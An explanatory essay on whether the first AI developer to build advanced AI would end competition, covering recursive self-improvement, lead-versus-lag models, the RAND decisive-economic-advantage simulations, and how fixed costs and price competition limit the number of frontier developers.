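# Would winning the race to advanced AI end competition between firms?

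## What it would mean for one AI developer to win

Frontier developers are the few companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Definitions vary, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economics paper on the market for AI models, defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task humans can, with physical work to follow once it has suitable hardware.

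Some developers and theorists think the first firm to build advanced AI would gain a lead that rivals could never close, making competition between firms irrelevant. Others expect rivals to copy the leader and customers to adopt the technology slowly, and they add that the leader would still depend on factories, permits and skilled people outside its control. The first half of what follows covers whether a winner would take all, and the second covers how belief in a single winner affects developers' speed and caution.

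### Four things the claim can mean

"Competition becomes irrelevant" is a slippery phrase, and two people can agree on it while expecting quite different events.

In the most modest version of winning, one firm becomes the only seller of advanced AI. Economists distinguish between competition in a market and competition for a market. The OECD's background note *Competition for-the-market* (2019) illustrates both with electricity. The retailers that sell power to households compete in a market. Each has a share of the customers and can expect to lose some if it raises its price. The national grid may have room for only one operator, so firms can compete only for the right to run the whole of it. A grid is expensive to build but cheap to extend to one more house, so a single network serves everyone for less than two would. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in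 *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw a tendency towards it in frontier AI, because training a model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little.

If that tendency ran its full course, AI would be a winner-take-all market, in which the first or best firm gets nearly all the reward. A patent race over a single molecule works this way, since the laboratory that comes second may get nothing. Web search has been closer to winner-take-most. Google has long handled the large majority of queries, but Bing and a few others survive on small shares. Even a small rival matters, because customers can switch to it if the leader's product gets worse or more expensive.

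If one firm sold all the AI, competition would end only if no rival could ever displace it. A sole seller can lose its position. Passengers can leave a railway for a road or an airline, and users can leave one social network for another, though only if enough of them move together, which is hard to arrange. A market in which one monopolist regularly replaces another still has a weaker sort of competition, and the prize may even push firms to innovate harder than a shared market would. The OECD also warned that a fierce opening contest can give way to a long period without any competition, and that a digital platform's monopoly, unlike a patent, has no expiry date.

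A broader version of the claim extends beyond the AI market. AI models have uses in almost every industry, and Vipra and Korinek wrote of AI firms that "in the limit, they may compete for the entire economy". In their later paper, Korinek and Vipra tied this outcome to AGI and called the scenario speculative but worth preparing for.

An AI firm could have the whole economy as its market in two ways. It might sell the same legal model to every law firm. Its business would be enormous, but the law firms would still compete with one another for clients, much as energy retailers do over a shared grid. Or it might keep its best model to itself and sell legal advice directly. Economists call this downstream vertical integration, and it is the approach that would displace firms in other industries.

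How far an AI developer could extend its lead into other industries depends on complements, the inputs that make AI more valuable and that AI cannot replace. Suppose a model designs a promising drug in an afternoon. Someone still has to make the compound, recruit patients for trials and win a regulator's approval, and an established drug company is better placed to do this than an AI developer. The developer could buy such a company or hire its staff, but either way it would have to pay whoever owns the complement.

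Winning could also mean gaining power that extends beyond markets. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. The holder could then create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Firms might still trade under such an order, but only on terms that agency allowed. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, adds an economic counterpart, a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance.

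The nearest historical case is probably the early Cold War, and the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses it as a comparison. For some years after the Second World War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower was appalled by the expected deaths, and the opportunity faded once Soviet bombers and missiles could strike back. It is debatable whether the advantage was ever decisive. In the online discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and doubted that a few atomic bombs would have defeated it. Grace observed that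 even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, no small group inside the project could easily have done so. Her point also applies to a company that has an advanced model, because it has no army and sits on some government's territory.

In the last version, developers may already be neglecting near-term profit because they expect one of the outcomes above. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) noted that AI companies regularly went years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, with its parent company covering the losses. A developer with that sort of backing could keep its best work off the market for years. Korinek and Vipra similarly took the entry of many firms into a still tiny market as a sign that investors expected very large rewards later.

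Losses are weak evidence that a developer believes in total victory, however. Many digital platforms lost money for years while competing to dominate one ordinary market. A developer that hoped for a third of a very large AI market could also rationally spend far more than it earned. Rivalry would still matter in this version, because a firm that cares little about this year's profit may care a great deal about whether a competitor gets there first. Such a firm has a motive to develop at full speed (racing) and not to deliberately go slower so that safety work can keep up (pacing). The motive depends on what the firm believes, so it would be just as strong if the belief were false.

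### The links in the argument

The argument that one firm would win permanently has four steps: a firm gets ahead, its lead grows, the lead turns into output or power, and rivals, customers and governments cannot respond in time. The argument needs all four, so someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a 24 per cent chance.

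A first-mover advantage is a head start that may or may not last, and it can lie in technology, in customers or in scarce inputs such as computing power. OpenAI had one after it released ChatGPT in 2022. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI still led clearly in users and revenue, but the leading developers' models had become close substitutes for one another, so most of its technical lead was gone. Researchers measure a technical lead by the lag, the time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has. Evidence on how long leads last comes from market data since 2023 and from the record of pioneers in earlier technologies.

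The argument depends mostly on the claim that the lead grows. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In a milder form, with no sudden jump, a developer whose internal model writes better code than its rivals' models can finish its next model sooner, and that model is even better at writing code. According to Korinek and Vipra, the leader pulls further away only if the difficulty of further progress does not rise too fast. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the leader slows down and the followers catch up.

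Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a leading project could extend its lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. He was replying to the common objection that no single project could do that. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them, and everyone can use what is published. Suppose the leader makes eleven discoveries a year and the runner-up makes ten, and both hoard them, while everyone else together makes a hundred and publishes them all. Both projects can use the hundred published discoveries, so the leader's margin over the runner-up grows by one discovery every year. If discoveries also speed up later discoveries, the margin grows faster.

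Kokotajlo also argued that if AI brought change like that of the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a lead of 30 to 300 years was then. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he judged one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and advised against including the post in a collection of the year's best. The toy model is still useful for seeing what the link depends on, above all secrecy.

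Secrets get out through leaks, spies, and products that competitors can study. People use "diffusion" to mean both this kind of imitation, in which rivals learn to build what the leader has built, and adoption, in which firms and people put AI to work. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, makes imitation easy because rivals can study the model the same day. Adoption can be slow, as when a hospital spends three years fitting a scan-reading model into its routines.

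Kokotajlo expected imitation to be slow relative to AI progress, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that would not speed up by the same factor. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also noted that England had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, as entrepreneurs and spies carried blueprints and expertise abroad, but he argued that whole economies leak more than single AI projects do. He may be right, but the speed of imitation and the strength of self-improvement are both empirical questions. Formal models show which combinations of the two make a lead grow, and measurements of what AI has added to research so far suggest which combination is realistic.

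A growing technical lead does not by itself give a company more output or power. To increase output, the company or its customers have to put the models to work, so adoption and complements matter again here. Sytsma distinguishes an AI system's capability from its deployment, the extent to which it does productive work across the economy, and notes that computing hardware, data centres and energy can cap deployment regardless of incentives. To gain power, the company would need something more specific, such as a new weapon, which may take materials and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence to develop, and may not work as planned outside the laboratory. Models in which other inputs limit the leader are relevant to whether a lead produces output or power, as are measurements of AI's effect on production.

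Slow adoption can hurt the leader. If rivals can copy a model within months but customers take years to reorganise around it, the leader loses its technical edge before most of the rewards arrive. The leader does best when customers adopt quickly and rivals imitate slowly. The statement that "AI is diffusing quickly" could describe either situation, because it could refer to copying by rivals or adoption by customers.

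Whether others could respond in time depends on who they are. Rivals might pool their research, though Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be harder to form than trade blocs, since AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. Customers might switch, or buy from two suppliers to avoid depending on one. Governments have the strongest powers to intervene. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize the world's resources without serious repercussions. He acknowledged that a very rapid and unexpected jump in capability could change this, and timing does seem to be the deciding factor. A legislature that needs two years to act can deal with a lead that builds over ten years, but perhaps not with one that builds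 over six months.

The versions of the claim depend on these links to different degrees. A natural monopoly over the sale of AI could arise without a widening technical lead, because the cost of training could drive out competitors whose models are just as good. To displace firms across the economy, a developer would have to turn its lead into output in one industry after another, and would need different complements in each. A decisive strategic advantage might come from a single narrow capability, such as a reliable way to disable an enemy's nuclear missiles, in which case it would require almost no adoption.

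## Models of whether a technical lead grows or fades

Suppose one developer's capability doubles every d months, and its nearest rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then L/d doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of six months, the ratio is about 1.6. With the same lag, the ratio is 4 if capability doubles every two months and 16 if it doubles every month. Faster progress therefore widens the capability gap even if the lag in months stays the same.

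The arithmetic requires a unit of capability that can meaningfully double, unlike an exam score. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) count AI software as having doubled when the same computers produce twice as much useful thinking. This could happen because each copy of the AI runs on half as many chips or because each copy does better work. By this measure, a follower whose software is 16 times worse than the leader's would need 16 times as many chips to keep up.

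The follower also speeds up, only later, so the ratio between the two firms can rise and fall while the time lag stays the same. Suppose the follower is always four months behind and both firms double every six months, which puts the leader 1.6 times ahead. On 1 January the leader has a breakthrough and starts to double every month. By 1 May, when the follower has the same breakthrough, the leader is 16 times ahead. The ratio stays at 16 while both firms double monthly. On 1 September the leader runs out of easy improvements and goes back to doubling every six months. The follower then closes in until it meets the same obstacle on the following 1 January, when the ratio is 1.6 again.

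So a lead can grow as a ratio while staying constant in months. The lag in months grows only if the leader gains something that the follower will not get on reaching the same stage, and it shrinks only if the follower finds a shortcut.

### Local takeoff or shared growth

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took seriously the idea of a local takeoff, in which one project's AI improves itself fast enough to outrun everyone else. If capability doubled every few days inside that project, a rival one month behind could be too far behind to compete. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, expected growth to be spread across the economy, with many firms contributing small innovations and trading them, so that no single firm would get far ahead of the economy that supplied it.

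Kokotajlo took a position between these two in 2019. He accepted that progress would be continuous and shared among many projects, but still put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more. Continuous progress can also be quick. Tom Davidson's model of AI development, reviewed in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, puts about three years between AI that can do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

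Kokotajlo later found that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in discoveries as a lead in time. Suppose again that the leader makes eleven secret discoveries a year and the runner-up ten, while everyone else publishes a hundred. After ten years the leader is ten discoveries ahead. The runner-up gains 110 a year, including the published ones, so it could make up ten in about 33 days. If everyone then works ten times faster, it could make up the same ten in about three days.

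If nobody had published anything, each project would have accelerated only as its own stock of ideas grew. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares this case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars at the same time, which shortens the time between them.

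The lag formula gives the same result. If published research shortens the doubling time from six months to one month, both firms benefit on the same day and the lag shrinks in proportion, from four months to about 20 days, so the ratio stays at 1.6. If each firm has to produce the speed-up internally, the lag stays at four months and the ratio rises to 16. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about how much of the acceleration would be private.

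Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff lasting several years would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century, unless the leader did a large share of the world's research. He guessed that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough, if one company did that much at the start. When a reader asked whether power might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

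The answer probably depends on the kind of winning. An army facing a new missile cares how much better the missile is than its defences. A customer deciding whether to sign a long contract with the leading AI firm may care more about how soon another firm will sell the same thing for less.

### When AI research accelerates itself

Whether progress inside a firm accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory in which AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. It starts with one AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs finish in four and a half months, so progress slows even though the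 workforce keeps doubling.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs write them in a month and a half. Each later doubling is faster still, and in theory the laboratory reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Growth neither speeds up nor slows down, but stays exponential at a steady rate, if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Eth and Davidson summarise these possibilities in one number, r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does all the research, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing. If r is 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. They call the accelerating case a software intelligence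 explosion, because it needs no new hardware.

Suppose each firm's software doubles in the first month after it automates its research, and the leader automates 120 days before the follower. With r = 0.7, the leader is about seven times ahead when the follower automates, but only about two and a half times ahead six months later. With r = 3, all the leader's doublings would fit into about 81 days if there were no limits, so the leader would reach some physical limit before the follower automates. The follower would then reach the same limit about four months after the leader. The technical lead in this second case is enormous but brief, and the leader wins permanently only if it uses those months to gain something that lasts, such as control over the supply of chips.

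How far software can improve therefore matters as much as how fast it improves. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance to the effective limits of software, the initial speed-up from automation, and the diminishing returns from having more AI researchers work in parallel.

Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. They found that progress had probably outpaced the growth in effort, which would put r above 1 and, in their model, implies acceleration once AI can do all the research. However, the human researchers behind this progress also had fast-growing computing power, and some of the progress may have depended on the extra experiments this allowed. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed stock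 of computers would limit experiments and that training each new model could take months. They think more efficient algorithms might ease both constraints, as they have before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. The condition also covers partial automation. It is stated in elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. Here the output is the rate of new algorithmic improvements, which better algorithms affect in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and this effect may be negative. They also make the AI more capable, and it then does more of the research. The size of this second effect is the elasticity of capability with respect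 to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of new improvements with respect to capability. Progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1.

In Eth and Davidson's case, where AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, the second loop has a strength of 1 and the total is 2 − 1/r. With r = 1.5, the total is 1.33 and progress accelerates. But if some research tasks still need people, and this cuts the loop's strength to 0.5, the total falls to 0.83 and progress fades, even though improvements are no harder to find. So someone can accept a high value of r and still doubt that a leader would pull away.

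Cunningham and colleagues list several shortages that could weaken the loop. For example, AI may lack the judgement to choose research questions, or the firm may run short of good data or of computers for experiments. Their rough calculation puts the loop below the threshold at present, though it seems to be getting stronger. To reach the threshold, one more point on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent, and they estimate that it raises it by about 9 per cent. They also warn that AI could become very good at a narrow range of optimisation tasks without improving much at work that customers pay for. The leader might then be years ahead on its internal research measures but barely ahead in its products.

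The effect of a shortage also depends on which firms face it. If both have run out of good data, the leader stalls while the follower catches up. If the leader has bought most of the available chips, the shortage mainly slows the follower.

### How followers shorten the lag

A follower seldom has to repeat everything the leader did. The easiest shortcut is to use what the leader has published. In 2017 researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A follower using a published idea lags by the time it takes to read the paper and run the experiments.

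Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders, for instance, had worked at OpenAI. Some of the most useful knowledge is about what doesn't work. An engineer who remembers which ten training methods failed can save a new employer from trying them, and it is hard to prevent this by contract.

A follower can also use a technique called distillation, in which it sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer much of the leader's visible performance without revealing how the leader achieved it, so the follower may still need its own research to make the next advance. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best model internal. But the leader then gives up the revenue from selling that model and, as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still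 Lead to DSA* notes, may lose out to projects that did sell theirs.

Faster research may not make imitation faster. Suppose copying an advance always takes three months, the time needed to recruit the right person. A leader three months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its imitator if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo had expected leaks and spying to fall behind in this way, but in the discussion under his review he was unsure whether that would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads when progress is shared. However, AI might make copying faster, since a capable research model might work out a rival's method from a few hints.

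Kokotajlo's review lists several advantages that accumulate for the leader. A firm known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, more users may provide more data, and large companies often lobby for regulations that make entry harder. These advantages can lengthen the follower's lag, measured in months. Recursive self-improvement alone does not lengthen it if the follower will later go through the same process.

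Catching up technically may not be enough, either. Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like those of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, can close a gap in capability while leaving a gap in how widely each side uses AI, and that they don't add data centres.

### The RAND model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma's RAND study combines these forces in one set of equations. It models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (x), how much they deploy it (z), and hardware (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

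The leader begins with a temporary head start, during which outside advantages push all three gaps up. After those advantages fade, the yearly changes are:

- change in x = λx·x + β·z
- change in z = ρ·x + λz·z, minus a penalty if z is larger than h
- change in h = λh·h + μ·y

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λx means that imitation closes the technology gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. A positive λx means that better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other parameters measure how one gap affects another. A bloc that uses more AI learns from the experience (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

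The last equation also contains y, the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly, y is x + z. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to appear, but when hardware is plentiful, the delay does not change whether the technology gap eventually closes.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is larger than β·ρ. The first condition fails if the technology gap strongly reinforces itself. The second can fail even when every gap tends to close by itself, because deployment improves the technology and better technology increases deployment. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If it is stronger than imitation and market saturation combined, a small lead grows.

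When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy more AI than its chips and data centres allow, so how much it learns depends on its hardware, h. Income pays for more hardware, which leads to better technology, which in turn raises income. With fast investment, the gaps widen if β·μ exceeds λx·(λh + μ). A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader at first but protect it later, if it is the only firm that can afford to build more.

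Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of numbers. In the "scaling wall", leads decay quickly and the links between gaps are weak. The "stable gap" has slower decay and moderate links, and the "development flywheel" has fast decay but very strong links. The last two rows of the table apply the conditions above to these numbers. A positive result means the gaps shrink, and a negative one means they widen.

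| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh (same value for each) | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| β, learning from deployment | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ, deployment due to better technology | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ, hardware bought with extra income | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware: λx·λz − β·ρ | +0.0575 | −0.0575 | −0.77 |
| Scarce hardware: λx·(λh + μ) − β·μ | +0.0595 | +0.005 | −0.07 |

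The scaling wall and the flywheel behave as their names suggest. The stable gap is stable only while hardware is scarce, as Sytsma assumes in that scenario. With plentiful hardware, the same numbers produce a widening gap. Even under scarcity, the gap closes so slowly that it would take roughly 32 years to halve, so it looks permanent in a 20-year simulation. The chip shortage protects the follower in this scenario, yet both blocs would be trying to end it.

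The flywheel result is less alarming than the figure of −0.77 suggests, because nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, and Sytsma describes both as lacking any empirical precedent. The example still shows that fast imitation alone does not guarantee convergence.

Divergence in this model is unusually fast. The gaps are natural logarithms, so as a gap doubles from 0.5 to 1, 2 and then 4, the ratio between the blocs rises from 1.6 to 2.7, 7.4 and 55. In the lag arithmetic, by contrast, two firms on the same exponential path keep a constant ratio. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead become very large but finite.

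### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. Sytsma drew most of the other parameters at random from wide ranges. In about 20 per cent of runs the system was stable, meaning that the lead would fade. Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, reached a hundredfold income gap within the 20 years. The remaining runs were unstable, but the gap grew slowly. On average, the leader's income in these runs ended only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, which seems too small a lead to call dominance.

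A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent for a three-month head start to 62 per cent for a two-year one. The length of the head start hardly affected the share of stable runs, because stability in this model depends on the feedback between the gaps, and the head start sets only their initial size.

In 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive, meaning the technology gap was self-reinforcing. This share partly reflects Sytsma's choice to draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that is 62.5 per cent positive. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that recursive self-improvement is the main route to dominance. Since λz is always negative, any positive λx breaks the second stability condition, so at most 37.5 per cent of runs could have converged,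 whatever the other parameter values.

Of roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, or about 78 per cent. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 did, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Someone who put the chance of a positive λx at one in four but accepted the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent across all of Sytsma's simulations. The published shares describe how the model behaves across the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of real-world outcomes.

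The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough estimate built on Eth and Davidson's work. Sytsma starts from software that doubles every six months and supposes that automation makes progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after imitation. This gives about 0.5 a year. The last assumption matters most here because the debate is about how much of a lead remains after imitation.

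Another problem with the conversion is that the calculation produces a yearly growth advantage, but the equation multiplies λx by the gap. With λx at 0.5, a leader whose technology is 10 per cent better gains only about 5 per cent a year from this effect, while a leader already a hundred times ahead would pull away by a factor of about ten every year. I doubt that an estimate of what happens when a firm first automates its research can support the tenfold figure.

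Sytsma also used the simulations to test whether a follower could respond. Once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, he changed the model to imitate a strong campaign of export controls and other restrictions against the leader. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the campaign prevented that gap in 93 per cent of those without a self-reinforcing technology term and about 12 per cent of those with one. The difference makes sense, though its size depends on the campaign's strength. The strongest version lowers λx by 0.06, so most positive values stay positive. Acting before the gap reached fivefold was more effective.

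### From blocs to firms

In the RAND model, each of the two blocs has its own workforce and economy. AI developers mostly share a workforce and an economy, so several of the equations would change if the leader and the follower were companies in the same country.

In the model, a firm needs extra income to get extra hardware. But a follower can raise money from investors or a rich parent company before it earns anything, then rent computers from the same suppliers as the leader, which weakens the reinvestment loop. Sharing suppliers does not always help the follower, though, because a leader that gets money early could reserve most of the next year's chips.

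Shared staff make imitation faster, and shared customers make a deployment gap less clear-cut. A bank can use both firms' models and move work from one to the other. Much of the benefit of AI also goes to customers, and the follower may be one of them. If the leader sells a good programming model and its terms allow it, the follower's engineers can use that model to build a competitor. A country could therefore gain a large economic lead from AI without any single developer in it gaining one.

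Whether a lead grows or fades matters for power as well as profit. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major nation could plausibly pull ahead of others technologically and win a war easily, but did not think the same of a corporation. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the United States government from within, through lobbying and activism assisted by its technology, rather than going to war with it. The lead would have to last long enough for the company to win over many officials, some of whom would presumably also be hearing from its rivals.

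Firms recover less easily than blocs from falling behind. A country still has its people and territory and can try again ten years later, but a developer that falls a few months behind may lose its customers, then its investors, and then the money to train another model. Its rival could end up alone in the market with a technical lead far smaller than the hundredfold gaps in the simulations.

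## Models of how many AI developers a market can hold

A developer can end up alone in the market without being far ahead technically. If customers spend enough to pay for only two frontier models, a third developer will lose money even if its model is as good as the others. Economists have studied this problem in industries from aircraft to soft drinks, and their explanations do not depend on self-improving AI.

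### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale. Korinek and Vipra describe pre-training, the long computation that produces a general model, as a large fixed cost that does not depend on the number of users. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to an application such as reading medical notes, adds a smaller fixed cost for each application. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, which is $130 per customer if spread over a million customers and $1.30 if spread over a hundred million.

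AI development also has economies of scope, because one model can check code, edit a letter and plan a holiday. A developer that already sells to programmers can start selling to lawyers for little more than the cost of fine-tuning. A legal AI specialist that trained a model from scratch would have to recover the whole training cost from lawyers.

The standard model of quantity competition, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, turns these costs into a number of firms. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles where customers buy the total. Suppose the price is a minus total sales, and each unit costs c to supply. With N firms, each sells (a − c)/(N + 1) units. Its margin on each unit is the same number, so it earns that number squared before fixed costs. If F is the fixed cost of one firm, the number of firms that break even is

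N = (a − c)/√F − 1

The table takes a = 150 and c = 30, so that a − c = 120.

| Fixed cost of each firm | Firms that break even | Sales of each firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 40 | 70 |
| 3,600 | 1 | 60 | 90 |

A ninefold rise in the fixed cost turns a market of five firms into a monopoly and raises the price from 50 to 90, even though the firms' products are equally good. The monopolist may also be very profitable. With a fixed cost of 1,700, a single firm makes 1,900 after paying it. If a second firm entered, each would earn 1,600 before fixed costs and lose 100 after paying them, so a potential entrant that expects the incumbent to stay will not enter.

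AI models go out of date quickly, so a developer has to pay the fixed cost of development again for each new generation, and each generation gives outsiders another chance to enter. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months one of its models ranked among the top three on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

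Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. If F started at 400 and tripled every year while demand stayed the same, the market would have room for two firms after one year, one after two and none after three. If the number of customers also tripled every year, the market would still have room for five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. They suspected that rising costs were already part of the reason some smaller developers had disappeared, such as Inflection AI, most of whose staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024 as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

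### Price competition and spending on quality

Quantity competition describes the market reasonably well when every data centre is full, because a developer that can't serve more customers gains nothing by cutting its price. A developer with spare capacity can win the whole market with a price cut. Suppose two developers each have a fixed cost of 400 and sell identical models that cost 30 a unit to run. If one charges 60, the other can charge 59 and take every customer. They undercut each other until the price reaches 30, and each loses 400. Economists call this Bertrand competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) gives the usual benchmark, in which identical goods sell at marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) and goods that differ sell for more.

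A developer that foresees this price war won't enter, and the firm already in the market can then charge 90 and keep 3,200. Fierce price competition can therefore leave fewer firms in the market than mild competition would.

Korinek and Vipra saw something close to Bertrand competition in November 2024, when the leading developers' prices reportedly barely covered the cost of running their models. Prices have kept falling since, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the developers' position as a "commodity trap", in which open models push prices towards marginal cost while staff and computing power remain enormously expensive.

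In the textbook model, a price war ends when the losers run out of money, but some AI developers have other sources of income. Meta could give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising. Even if only one firm were left selling frontier models, it could not charge customers more than its advantage over the free alternative was worth to them. Suppose the best paid model is worth $10 a month more than a free one to each of 20 million customers. The seller can then earn at most $200 million a month above its running costs. If free models catch up after four months, it earns at most $800 million, too little to cover a $1 billion training bill. If they take eight months, it can earn up to $1.6 billion, which is enough.

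So far the fixed cost has come from outside, as if a regulator had set it. Developers actually choose how much to spend on a model, and they spend more when winning customers is worth more. The economist John Sutton showed that some industries remain concentrated for this reason, however large they become. In a simple version of his model, customers buy whichever product offers the most quality for the money, and improving quality by 1 per cent costs a firm γ per cent more. If firms enter until none makes a profit, their number satisfies

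N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

The formula does not include the size of the market. With γ = 1, the market has room for two firms, each of which spends a quarter of the market's total revenue on quality. If that revenue grows from $4 billion to $40 billion, each firm's spending grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, and a third firm still can't make a profit. If quality is harder to buy, firms stop outspending one another sooner. With γ = 4.5, for example, the market has room for four.

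In Sutton's model, market growth causes costs to grow, so even a hundredfold increase in AI revenue would not necessarily support many more developers.

How many developers the market will support depends partly on how much more customers pay for a better model, which theorists have had to guess. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that price rises less than in proportion to quality, but allows that someone who expects exceptionally transformative AI might assume the reverse. It studies a single seller and leaves competition to later work. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes several developers but takes their small number as given. Sutton's formula also assumes that all customers want the same kind of quality. A hospital that needs to run a model on its own computers may prefer a weaker one that it can run there, and such differences leave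 room for more firms.

### Data, networks and switching costs

A firm can also gain from being large because its customers improve the product or find it hard to leave. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of losses often ended in what economists call tipping, with one or two survivors earning monopoly profits.

Network effects caused much of the tipping. A messaging service is useless to someone whose friends all use another, but a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gains little from its other users. Network effects could still develop if outsiders build tools for the most popular model and customers then choose it for the tools. Outsiders had built more than a hundred thousand customised versions of ChatGPT by late 2024, and Korinek and Vipra thought this might be the first step in turning ChatGPT into a platform.

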